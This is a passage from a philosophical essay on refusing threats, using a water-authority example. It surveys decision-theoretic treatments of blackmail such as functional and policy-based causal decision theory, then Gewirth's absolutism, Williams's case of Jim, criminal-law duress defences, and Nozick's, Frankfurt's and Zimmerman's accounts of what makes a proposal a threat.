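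This assumes that p is the same for payers and refusers. If the people who still write to a known refuser mostly mean it, p is higher for those letters, and refusal must reduce the number of letters by more to be the better policy. Kidnapping and ransomware provide some data on how much refusal reduces the number of threats.

### Reputation in repeated dealings

An authority that considers only the effects of each act can still have a good reason to refuse if other strangers will hear of it. Refusing one letter loses an expected 9 more lives than paying. But if the authority receives 20 letters a year when it is known to pay and 1 when it is known to refuse, a reputation for refusing saves 10 lives a year, so a refusal that established the reputation would make up for those 9 lives within a year. People on the source-neutral side need not object, because that calculation already included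 a term, f, for the letters that a payment brings.

This works only for an agent that connects its payments with the demands it receives. The online post *Implicit extortion* describes a party who asks a target for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the target does not pay. A human would recognise this as extortion. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, might learn to pay because that works best, treating the attacks as a natural hazard.

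A reputation for refusing is also useful only if there may be later threats to deter. An authority that will close next month gains nothing by refusing its last threatening letter. If everyone knows that it will pay the last one, refusing the second-to-last gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

### Commitment before the threat

The authority could instead commit itself before any letter arrives, for instance by persuading the legislature to outlaw such payments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this kind of commitment "binding" and discusses it in connection with Newcomb's problem. There, a clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial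 that someone who can commit to taking one box before the predictor acts should do so. Threats have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that even agents who would pay once the letter had come would give something up beforehand to make refusal binding.

Schwarz adds that an agent who has bound itself makes no decision when the time comes but carries out the plan like an automaton. An official who refuses the stranger because the law forbids payment has not judged that refusing is best that day, so nobody has to defend that judgement. This makes commitment the least disputed way to refuse. Its difficulties are practical, because someone must foresee the threat, have a way to commit, and let the threatener know about the commitment.

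Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses an example that Derek Parfit named after Thomas Schelling, which shows why the threatener has to know how the target will respond. A robber threatens to shoot a householder's children one by one unless he gets the gold in the safe. The householder takes a drug that brings on temporary madness and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer have any effect, so the robber may as well flee. As Barnett observes, this robber cannot predict what people will do, and the drug works because he can see the result. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports that, surprisingly, a target may benefit from being perfectly predictable to the threatener, because the threatener can then verify the target's commitments. It is unclear whether better prediction helps targets overall, since threateners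 can make commitments too.

An authority that ought to have committed itself to a policy should not always act as though it had. Barnett gives a counterexample, based on an idea of Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer, but people who preregistered last year get $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and join, but someone who thinks there is a chance c that they preregistered should join only if c is at least 0.5, because the expected value of joining is 100c − 50 dollars. An authority that may have forgotten to announce a refusal policy is in the same position if strangers respond only to announcements.

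An authority also cannot foresee every threat, so it might bind itself in general to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. Schwarz finds this proposal in the work of Wolfgang Spohn but doubts that people who follow it would do better. A demon might seek out people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem and make them poorer, so that people who would take both boxes do better. A reader replied that such demons are rare, while people constantly trust others because of their character. The reply looks right for threats, because extortionists are common and benefactors who seek out people willing to pay extortionists are not.

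A person may also keep to a plan with no drug or statute to enforce it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can do this even when the plan conflicts with the agent's current preferences. Some rest on the rationality of not reconsidering, and others on the idea that one should follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to choices against one's preferences. Two recent decision theories go further and treat choosing a policy as part of choosing an act.

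### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast functional decision theory with two older theories. An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects, and one who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Whatever depends on the function varies with its output, including another person's accurate prediction of the decision. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum without either affecting the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor is related in the same way to the person whose choice she predicts.

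In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a functional agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. The agent treats natural hazards differently. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The functional agent smokes, since the lesion does not depend on any prediction of what the agent will do. Corrosion in a sluice gate is like the lesion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) treats termites the same way in a puzzle about a letter, because whether they infest the house does not depend on what the owner would pay.

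Their main example of a threat is a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once run, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000. Only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. Since publication would harm her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay, because once the program is running they must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this and targets them. A functional agent reasons that if its decision procedure led it to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and not run the program. It therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never targets it.

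The theory recommends refusal only when refusing costs less on average than paying. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Paying always costs $1,000, whereas refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100, so the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) This is the threat-rate condition with q₁ = 1, p = 1 and a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use ordinary expected utility, so w is 1. An agent who multiplied the chance of disaster by five would count the $900 as about $4,500 and pay.

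### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett reaches similar verdicts without the appeal to mathematical functions. Both theories use diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the question is where in the diagram the agent imagines making a change. A causal agent imagines setting its act, and calculates

EU(a) = the sum over outcomes o of Cr(o | do(ACT = a)) × U(o)

Here Cr is the agent's degree of belief, U is utility, and "do" means that the agent sets the variable directly and considers only its effects. Barnett replaces ACT = a with POLICY = πₐ, where πₐ is being the kind of agent that does a in this situation. The policy causes both the act and any accurate prediction of it, so varying the policy varies both.

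Barnett tests this on a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised. A researcher with a copy of a wealthy AI agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100 to deactivate it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent may alter itself so that it always refuses. A causal agent treats the probability of release, c, as fixed. It expects to lose $150c if it alters itself and $100c if it doesn't, so it doesn't, and the researcher releases the virus. A policy-based agent recognizes that a policy of paying makes the release almost certain, so it chooses to refuse.

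Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent choosing policies on causal grounds would fail here, because the researcher already has the copy. Barnett answers that the policy in the diagram is the original source code, which caused both the copy's behaviour and the agent's own. More generally, Barnett takes the policy to be the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding. That may be a file or pseudocode on a napkin for a program, and a collection of neurons for a person.

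Barnett prefers this account because of a difficulty in functional decision theory. A mathematical function has only one output for each input, so a functional agent who asks what would happen if the function gave a different output is supposing something impossible. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could "prove" that any option is as good as it likes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for handling such suppositions. Schwarz raised the same worry when refereeing their paper for a journal, and asked why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain way, which is possible. Barnett's agent does something close to this.

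### A private, anonymous, one-off threat

Suppose the stranger's letter is private, anonymous and unique, so no one else will learn how the authority responds and no similar letter will ever come. Reputation then gives no reason to refuse, and commitment gives one only if the authority has already bound itself. Under the other two theories, whether the authority has a reason to refuse depends on why the stranger chose it. The table shows the results, assuming that where the letter depends on the authority's policy, the dependence is strong enough to meet the threat-rate condition.

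| What the stranger did before writing | Reputation | Prior commitment | Policy-based causal theory | Functional theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote to every authority in the country without looking into any | pay | refuse only if already bound | pay | pay |
| Studied how this authority decides, and expected it to pay | pay | refuse only if already bound | refuse | refuse |
| Studied another authority that had independently arrived at the same procedure | pay | refuse only if already bound | pay | refuse |

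In the first row, the letter would have come whatever this authority's policy was, so the threat is like a natural hazard, and a prior commitment would only have done harm. If all the authorities reason alike and the stranger was counting on that, a functional agent may refuse here too. The last two theories give different answers in the third row. Barnett requires a physical route from the agent's policy to the prediction, and there is none when two procedures match by coincidence. If both authorities had taken the procedure from one ministry manual, the manual would be the common cause and Barnett's authority would refuse as well.

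Threats from real strangers fall between the cases in the table. If the authority thinks that 1 in 20 such letters would have come even if it were known to refuse, q₀ / q₁ is 0.05. It should then refuse if w = 1, but pay if it applies a weight of 5 only to the catastrophe.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill sees a serious problem in intermediate cases, where the predictor has nothing like a copy of the agent's reasoning. She might have noticed only that, in Newcomb's problem, Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading, MacAskill argues, a functional agent treats this as a mere correlation and ignores it. An authority that reasoned this way would pay a stranger who knew only that northern authorities tend to pay, but refuse one who had read its files. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor's sophistication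 could reverse what one ought to do. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a poorer model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it. But Soares and Levinstein concede that the theory still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. Without one, the authority cannot say how much of the dependence remains when the predictor relies on a rough stereotype.

### Someone who has already received the threat

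The best-known objection concerns the victim's choice after the blackmail letter has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so someone who would refuse may still be blackmailed. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Agents who follow functional decision theory refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz cannot see how this bears on the choice: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

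The objection is at least as strong for the water authority. Once the letter has come and the authority has settled on a probability of 1 in 10,000, refusing leads to 9 more expected deaths than paying. A blackmail victim who refuses bears the loss personally. If the authority refuses, the people who might drown are those living below this dam, while the benefit of being an authority that refuses goes mostly to people in situations where no letter arrived.

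Defenders reply that losses should be counted from before the letter is sent. Out of 10,000 refusers who meet Yudkowsky and Soares's imperfect blackmailer, about 9 get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of about $9 million. All 10,000 payers get the letter and lose $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million. An agent that plans to refuse but pays when the letter comes is a payer, and the blackmailer will treat it as one.

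Schwarz accepts the arithmetic and agrees that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but would rather compare theories by how well their followers do in each decision problem, however the problem arose. By that test, the payer does better whenever there is a letter. Schwarz admits that this choice of test cannot be proved correct. A reader raised another defender's argument that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the victim in the blackmailer's reasoning, whose refusal keeps the real victim safe. Schwarz answered that people can be sure they are real, and that nothing they do could make them hypothetical.

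MacAskill has a harsher version of the objection. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. A functional agent takes the left box and burns, because agents disposed to take it save $100 and almost never find a bomb. MacAskill holds that when no uncertainty is left, one should take the option with the best payoff. Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replies that the agent should judge a choice by the probabilities that held before the note. The case as described implies that things could have turned out otherwise, and someone who counts those chances will find the policy a good one.

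Barnett's theory also requires the agent to ignore what it has observed since its policy took shape, including the arrival of a letter. Barnett illustrates this with a psychologist who flips a coin. On tails he asks for $5, and on heads he pays $1,000,000 to anyone he predicted would hand over the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails. Barnett's agent pays, because the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50 before the flip. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for this verdict, but defends it by pointing to a case of Parfit's where the same trait is plainly useful. A driver stranded in the desert, who cannot lie convincingly, gets a lift only by being someone who will keep a promise to pay once home.

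Schwarz suggests another way to make people refuse blackmail, which is to change what they want. Someone proud enough to prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to giving in will refuse on causal grounds, so sensible blackmailers will leave them alone. This may well explain why people do refuse. But it works better for threats involving embarrassing secrets than for threats involving dams, because the pride has to outweigh the harm. Refusing on policy grounds also gets harder as the threatened harm grows, but it gets easier as the demand grows, which is not true of refusing out of a fixed amount of pride.

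The argument has lately moved towards what the two sides are evaluating. MacAskill would assess acts and dispositions separately, so that refusing can be the right disposition to have but the wrong act when the letter comes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that functional agents are in effect "cooperating with your past self", which would keep their practical conclusions but place them outside decision theory. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is over what the project of decision theory is. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) treats the puzzles about predictors as a new form of the old argument over paying blackmailers. Others still think there is a right answer, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends functional decision theory against its critics as correct.

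If a known refuser would get few enough letters, nearly everyone in the dispute would advise the authority to set up, before the first letter comes, an office that refuses. They disagree about what an official with discretion and no earlier commitment should do on receiving a secret letter. MacAskill and Schwarz would have the official pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have the official refuse if the stranger had accurately predicted the authority's response. If the stranger wrote without any regard to the authority's policy, none of these arguments supports refusal. Anyone who thinks the authority may refuse even then needs a reason unrelated to the number of letters.

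## The view that the harm is the threatener's responsibility

If a stranger threatens every water authority in the country without looking into any of them, deterrence gives the authority no reason to refuse the stranger's demand. On the responsibility view, the authority may still refuse, because the stranger would be responsible for the deaths if the stranger then blew up the dam. This holds whether the threat is a single secret one or the hundredth public one.

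### Abrams and the terrorists

Alan Gewirth defended a strong form of this idea in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), reprinted in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992). Gewirth imagines political extremists who have obtained nuclear weapons and released a kidnapped scientist to confirm it. They threaten to destroy a large city unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. They have already murdered several prominent residents, so the threat is credible. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse.

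For Gewirth, someone infringes a right by failing in the corresponding duty, and violates the right if the failure is unjustified. A right is absolute if nothing could justify infringing it. Gewirth thinks the mother's right not to be tortured to death by her son is absolute. But the residents also have a right to life, so he needs to explain why Abrams does not violate it by refusing.

Gewirth rejects three familiar explanations. The first is that Abrams does not intend the deaths in the city, but a manufacturer who knowingly puts carcinogens in food is responsible for the resulting cancers without intending them. The second is that Abrams lets the residents die and does not kill them, but someone who will not throw a rope to a drowning man is also to blame. The third is that Abrams owes his mother respect, which matters more than good consequences. Gewirth replies that it is hard to see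 how Abrams respects the thousands of people he could have saved and did not.

Gewirth accepts the principle of the intervening action as the explanation. Suppose that C suffers a harm as a result of something A does or fails to do, but that B acts in between, knowing the circumstances and either intending the harm or causing it recklessly. B's act is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. Gewirth says that A is therefore not morally responsible for the harm. Here A is Abrams, B is the terrorists and C is the people of the city. Gewirth illustrates the principle with Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his demonstrations. On the principle, the opponents who intervened were responsible.

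Gewirth calls it a fallacy to infer that, because Abrams is justified in refusing, the deaths that follow from his refusal are justified too. In his view, the terrorists' act remains unjustified, so the residents keep their absolute right to life, and the terrorists, not Abrams, violate it.

The principle supports only half of the distinction the water authority wants. It seems to relieve the authority of responsibility for a flood that follows a refusal, because the stranger's act comes between the two. Nobody's act comes between a neglected sluice gate and the flood, but the principle does not establish that the authority is responsible in that case. As a student pointed out in a class on the essay at Pomona College, it does not settle whether someone who let hundreds of people die of a disease would be responsible for their deaths. The authority's duty to repair the gate has to come from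 somewhere else, such as the duty to throw the rope.

Suppose that a disease, rather than a terrorist, will destroy the city unless Abrams tortures his mother. If her right is absolute, he must still refuse, but Gewirth could not appeal to the principle of the intervening action, because no one's act intervenes. He would have to rely on his two other grounds: Abrams may not use his mother merely as a means, and nobody may protect some people's rights by violating another right that is at least as important. If those grounds are enough to forbid the torture when the danger is a disease, they are enough when it is a bomb, and the intervening action serves only to clear Abrams of blame for the city's destruction. The water authority can use the principle only to clear itself of blame in the same way, since the stranger wants money and has not asked it to torture anyone.

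### Jim and the captives

The best-known case of this kind comes from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), in which Bernard Williams imagines Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to other protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, a subordinate called Pedro will kill all twenty as planned. The captives beg Jim to accept.

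A utilitarian thinks it is obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams objected to the reasoning, which makes Jim as responsible for what he fails to stop Pedro doing as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility and rejected it. He thought each person has a special responsibility for their own acts, and that it is misleading to treat the killings as something Jim brings about through Pedro, as if Pedro had no intentions of his own. Williams still thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that this was obvious.

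Gewirth starts from a similar view of responsibility but concludes that Jim must not shoot. He widens the mother's right into a right of all innocent people not to be "the intended victims of a homicidal project". The ban covers those who accept the project's conditions in the hope of preventing something worse, as Jim would be doing if he shot. So two philosophers can agree that the killings would be Pedro's doing and still disagree about whether Jim should shoot, because they differ on how strictly to forbid his own act.

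Jim's case is also not quite a deliberate threat. The captain did not arrange the executions to get anything out of Jim, and they would have gone ahead if Jim had never come. Whether the captain's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline we compare it with.

### Trivial demands and people who yield

Gewirth quotes with approval Philippa Foot's remark that if Abrams had a duty to kill his mother to save the city, anyone who wanted us to do wrong would only have to threaten to do something worse. The stranger exploits this weakness in catastrophe-weighting rules. Gewirth does not think we should always refuse to give in to threats, though the remark seems to support that. He says that if someone threatens to kill innocent hostages unless we break a fairly unimportant promise, breaking it is obviously right.

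That concession fits badly with the principle. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, considers a hostage-taker who demands only that we break a trivial promise, and doubts that the principle gives the right result. The hostage-taker's act still comes between our refusal and the deaths, so on the principle we could keep the promise, let the hostages die and bear no responsibility. Restricting the principle to demands that we violate someone's rights would avoid this result, but Green asks why it should be right about responsibility in those cases if it is wrong in the others, and it is hard to see a good answer.

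In his other test, Abrams gives in to the terrorists' threat and kills his mother. His act comes between the threat and her death, and he knows the circumstances and intends to kill her, so the principle implies that the terrorists are not responsible for her death. Hardly anyone would accept that. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, describes the ordinary moral use of "coercion" in nearly the opposite way. Saying that A coerced B implies that A acted at least prima facie wrongly, and that it is prima facie wrong to hold B fully responsible for what B did.

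Anderson's (2008) account of coercion can explain why the stranger differs from rust without making responsibility depend on whose act came last. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson criticizes most theories for focusing on how the victim's options change and neglecting the coercer. People seldom become able to coerce by accident. They usually have to acquire a weapon, let others know about it and prepare for countermeasures, and Anderson argues that the coercer's will is chiefly responsible for the shape of the encounter. On this account, the stranger is to blame for setting up the choice, whether the authority pays or refuses, but the authority may still be to blame for choosing badly.

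The obvious repair is to assign most of the responsibility to the stranger and the rest to an authority that could have prevented the deaths cheaply, but this still lets a threatener get the money by threatening more people. Suppose the authority's share is a tenth. It would then count the 10 expected deaths as 1, which equals the loss from paying, so a stranger who threatened a slightly larger city would get the money. Any other fixed discount has the same problem. A larger threat would make no difference if the authority bore no responsibility at all, but that version of the view gives the wrong answer about the hostages and the promise.

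### Demands for money

Most extortionists want money, and the moral argument for refusing is weakest when they do. If the authority pays, it fails to fund safety work that would have saved one life. That loss is a failure to rescue, and the authority uses nobody as a means, so Gewirth's constraint does not apply. What he says about the trivial promise suggests that the authority should pay.

The principle of the intervening action does not help to condemn payment either. If the stranger spends the money on explosives for another dam, the stranger's act intervenes again, between the payment and the second flood. Someone who uses the principle to excuse refusing must therefore also excuse paying, and cannot object that ransom funds later crimes. Someone who holds the policy view can make that objection, because it concerns the consequences of paying, not who is to blame for them.

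Perhaps the view still shows that nobody has to hand over their savings whenever a villain asks, even if a stranger will suffer for the refusal. This has some force for a private person, but much less for a public body that holds the money to keep residents safe. A similar point applies in the law of negligence. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely and deliberately. People whose job includes keeping wrongdoers out cannot defend themselves by saying that a wrongdoer did the harm.

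Neither a permission nor a constraint changes the size of the harm. Suppose a fence would halve the chance of sabotage at the dam, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, at a cost equivalent to 3 lives. It would save 5 expected lives, so it is worth building. An authority that counted threatened deaths at half weight would value the fence at 2.5 lives and not build it. The responsibility view does not support this discount, because it concerns what the authority may refuse to do when someone demands it, and the stranger is not demanding a fence.

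Gewirth contrasts the "abstract absolutist", who considers only the two options the terrorists have set out and cares mainly about avoiding guilt himself, with the "concrete absolutist", who looks for other options. He says Abrams and the authorities should try to talk to the terrorists, publicise their grievances and search hard for the bomb. Abrams should also remember that people who make such threats may not keep their word, and that giving in may bring worse demands, as Hitler's demands grew after Munich. Green reads Gewirth as holding that Abrams must still refuse if all of this fails.

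### Constraints that give way

Many people who accept a constraint against torturing or killing the innocent think it no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. Even Robert Nozick left the question open. H. L. A. Hart, in another essay that Nino reprints, describes Nozick's moral landscape as containing only rights, "except possibly the moral permissibility of avoiding what he terms catastrophe".

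Gewirth answers that the argument from disaster also works in reverse. The critic imagines a case in which respecting a right would lead to something terrible, and concludes that the right has exceptions. One can just as well describe a right whose infringement would be unspeakably evil in itself, and conclude that it has none. This shows that the critic cannot win merely by inventing cases, but it does not show which of the two evils it is more important to avoid. Jerrold Levinson criticised the essay in the same journal in 1982, and Gewirth maintained his thesis in a reply, *There are absolute rights* (1982).

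Official bodies have taken both sides. The Landau Commission, which examined how Israel's General Security Service interrogated terrorist suspects, found the methods "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (2016) examines this conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, treats the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the European Convention as absolute. Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an 'absolute right'?*, separates the question of whether other considerations can ever displace such a right from the question of what exactly it forbids. A court that refuses to displace the right may still have to judge whether a given treatment is severe enough to violate it.

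For an agent that gives catastrophe extra weight, a constraint with a threshold brings back the original problem. Suppose the microbiologist from earlier, whose plague has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a billion people, now demands that the authority kill an innocent employee, and the constraint against doing so gives way at 300 deaths. An authority that minimises expected deaths whenever the constraint allows counts 100 expected deaths, so it refuses. A risk-weighted authority with r(x) = x⁵ counts the same threat as about 500, so it kills the employee if it measures the threshold by its own rule. A maximin authority considers only the billion deaths, so no realistic threshold would stop it if the killing removed the worst case. An authority can avoid this by measuring the threshold in plain expected deaths, whatever rule it uses elsewhere, but the microbiologist can still exceed that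 threshold with a more convincing threat.

An absolute constraint avoids this vulnerability, which is a real advantage for anyone worried about exploitation. But the agent must also refuse to torture or kill one innocent person when doing so really would save the city from burning.

### Threats and hazards in criminal law

Criminal courts distinguish between people who broke the law under pressure from another person and people who did so under pressure from events. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, has a section for each.

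Section 2.09 gives defendants a duress defence if someone coerced them into the crime by using or threatening unlawful force against them or another person, and if "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation would have been unable to resist. Section 3.02, on choice of evils, justifies conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a harm, provided that the harm is greater than the one the law in question aims to prevent. Section 3.02 is source-neutral in the sense used here, since it covers harms from both floods and gunmen, and Section 2.09 expressly allows people who acted under threat to rely on it.

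The two sections can give different results when the defendant does at least as much harm as they avoid. Suppose a gunman threatens to shoot a dam operator who won't open the gates, and the operator obeys, although two campers in the channel below will drown. Section 3.02 offers no defence because two deaths are worse than one, but a jury could excuse the operator under section 2.09. If the operator is instead trapped by rising water and can escape only by opening the gates and drowning the campers, section 3.02 still offers no defence, and neither does section 2.09, because nobody has threatened unlawful force.

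So under the Code, someone who yields to a threat can get more leniency than someone who yields to a natural hazard. Its drafters explained that the law can still punish the person who made the threat, whereas if the courts excused someone who had acted because of a natural event, nobody would answer for the harm. This is close to Gewirth's view that the threatener is the one responsible, though he used it to clear the person who refused rather than to excuse the person who gave in.

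English courts instead draw the line at whether someone demanded the crime. Duress by threats covers a defendant who committed a crime because someone threatened death or serious injury unless they did so. Duress of circumstances covers a defendant who did so to escape such a danger when no one had demanded the crime. This second defence grew out of driving cases in the 1980s, including *R v Willer* (1986), in which a man drove on to a pavement to get away from a gang. The danger came from people, but they had not told him to drive there. The boundary is not always sharp. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said that his wife had threatened to kill herself unless he drove her son to work, and the Court of Appeal treated this as duress of circumstances, although she had plainly made a demand. The classification matters little, because the jury asks much the same questions either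 way: whether the defendant reasonably feared death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same.

In English law, neither defence is available for murder. The House of Lords settled this for threats in *R v Howe* (1987), and the usual authority for necessity is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. An English court would therefore convict both Abrams and Jim of murder, whereas under the Model Penal Code Jim could at least argue that one death was a lesser evil than twenty. The English rule is the closest either system comes to a legal duty to refuse a threatener, but its purpose is to protect the innocent person whom the defendant would have to kill, and it applies equally to starving sailors and people threatened by gangsters.

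In other cases, the excuse gives no support to a duty to refuse. A court that excuses a defendant accepts that the defendant did what the law forbids, but finds that it would be unfair to punish someone overwhelmed by fear. It does not decide that giving in was right or that holding out was required. The excuse also fits officials badly, since an official who has weeks to consider a threatening letter and is in no personal danger can hardly claim that fear left no choice. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet has normally committed no offence, so there is nothing to excuse.

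## What makes a proposal a threat: the choice of baseline

An authority that refuses threateners but still repairs dams must be able to tell which letters are threats. Many proposals are harder to classify than the engineer's letter and the stranger's, because a threat and an ordinary offer can have the same form. A robber and a drug company can both truthfully say "your money or your life". We call only the robber's proposal a threat, because the robber would make the listener worse off, whereas the company would leave a sick person as sick as before.

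"Worse off" means worse off than at some baseline, so a test for threats has to specify one. Anderson describes the usual method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion. A conditional proposal has two branches, one for each response the recipient might give, and the method compares the branch the recipient likes less with the baseline. For a robber's victim, that branch is keeping the wallet and getting hurt. People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. For a holiday salesman's customer, it is keeping the money and getting no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman has made an offer. The method works well as long as people agree about what is normal.

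### The expected course of events

Most later writers start from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In Nozick's account, P threatens Q by saying that if Q does a certain thing, P will make the result worse for Q than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If P proposes to make the result better, the proposal is an offer.

A threat also differs from a warning in P's reason for planning the harm. In a threat, part of that reason is that the harm makes Q's choice less attractive. The lecture handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) applies this condition to an employer who announces that the firm will close if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if they would rather stay in business and commit to closing only to frighten the workers. They are giving a warning if they would prefer to close a unionised firm and are just informing the workers. The disputed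 case is an employer who really would close but mentions it to sway the vote. Nozick's remarks about a teacher suggest that this is also a warning. To make a lazy student work, a teacher may say that the student is going to fail, but the teacher does not fail students to make laziness less attractive.

"Expected" can mean predicted, as when we expect the sun to rise, or morally required, as when we expect people to keep their promises. The same course of events is usually expected in both senses, but not in Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

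When the predicted and morally required courses of events differ, Nozick's rule is to use whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, so the owner's proposal is a threat. Suppose instead that a dealer who has always sold an addict a dose for $20 now refuses unless the addict also beats somebody up. In the morally required course, we may assume, the dealer sells no drugs. The addict prefers the predicted course, so this proposal is also a threat.

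The rule gives plausible answers about the slave and the addict, but it always selects the baseline that makes the proposal look worse. This is a problem for an agent that intends to refuse threats. If a contractor who has inspected the dam at half price for years now asks for the full price, Nozick's rule counts this as a threat, because the authority prefers the old arrangement. Michael Gorr went further, asking why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines diverge. Anderson replies that, on Gorr's view, an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

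### Taking the proposer out of the scene

Harry Frankfurt, in *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), objected that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than they were but has only made them a worse offer. He suggested comparing a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. By this test, the merchant makes an offer at any price, because the customers would have no goods to buy without the merchant. The slave-owner makes a threat, because there would be no beating without the slave-owner.

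By this comparison alone, the dealer makes an offer, and so does a passer-by who names a price for rescuing a drowning swimmer, because without them the addict would have no dose and the swimmer would drown. Frankfurt therefore adds that refusing a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. According to the companion handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), this requires that the recipient cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere and would suffer a serious loss of welfare without it, and that the proposer demands an unfair price. The dealer meets these conditions, and so does a greedy rescuer. But deciding whether a price is unfair requires the moral judgement that Frankfurt's subtraction seemed to avoid.

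It is also unclear how much of the proposer's involvement the baseline should leave out. Stuart Armstrong, who writes on decision theory, imagines a photographer who accidentally photographs an adulterous couple and charges them for suppressing the picture. If the baseline leaves out the photographer, there is no picture, so the proposal is a threat. If it leaves out only the demand, a magazine publishes the picture as it normally would, so the photographer has offered the couple a favour.

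Frankfurt thought that whether a danger comes from a person or from nature makes no difference to freedom. He imagines a traveller at a fork in a road who will face an avalanche if he goes left. In one version someone on the hillside will start it, and in the other natural conditions will cause it. If an irresistible desire to live sends the traveller to the right both times, Frankfurt sees no reason to say that he acts more freely in one case than in the other. This source-neutral claim is only about freedom, so someone who holds the policy view can accept it.

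### An account without rights

David Zimmerman asked whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and hunger. Socialists and free-market liberals both treat this as a dispute about freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would have to decide whether capitalism was just before they could say whether it was coercive, and Zimmerman thought the second question would no longer interest anyone by then.

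Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, keeps the predicted course of events as the baseline and concedes that the slave-owner makes a genuine offer. On his account, though, an offer coerces if the recipient would strongly prefer another feasible starting position and the proposer actively prevents the recipient from reaching it. The slave would much rather be free, freedom is feasible, and the owner prevents it.

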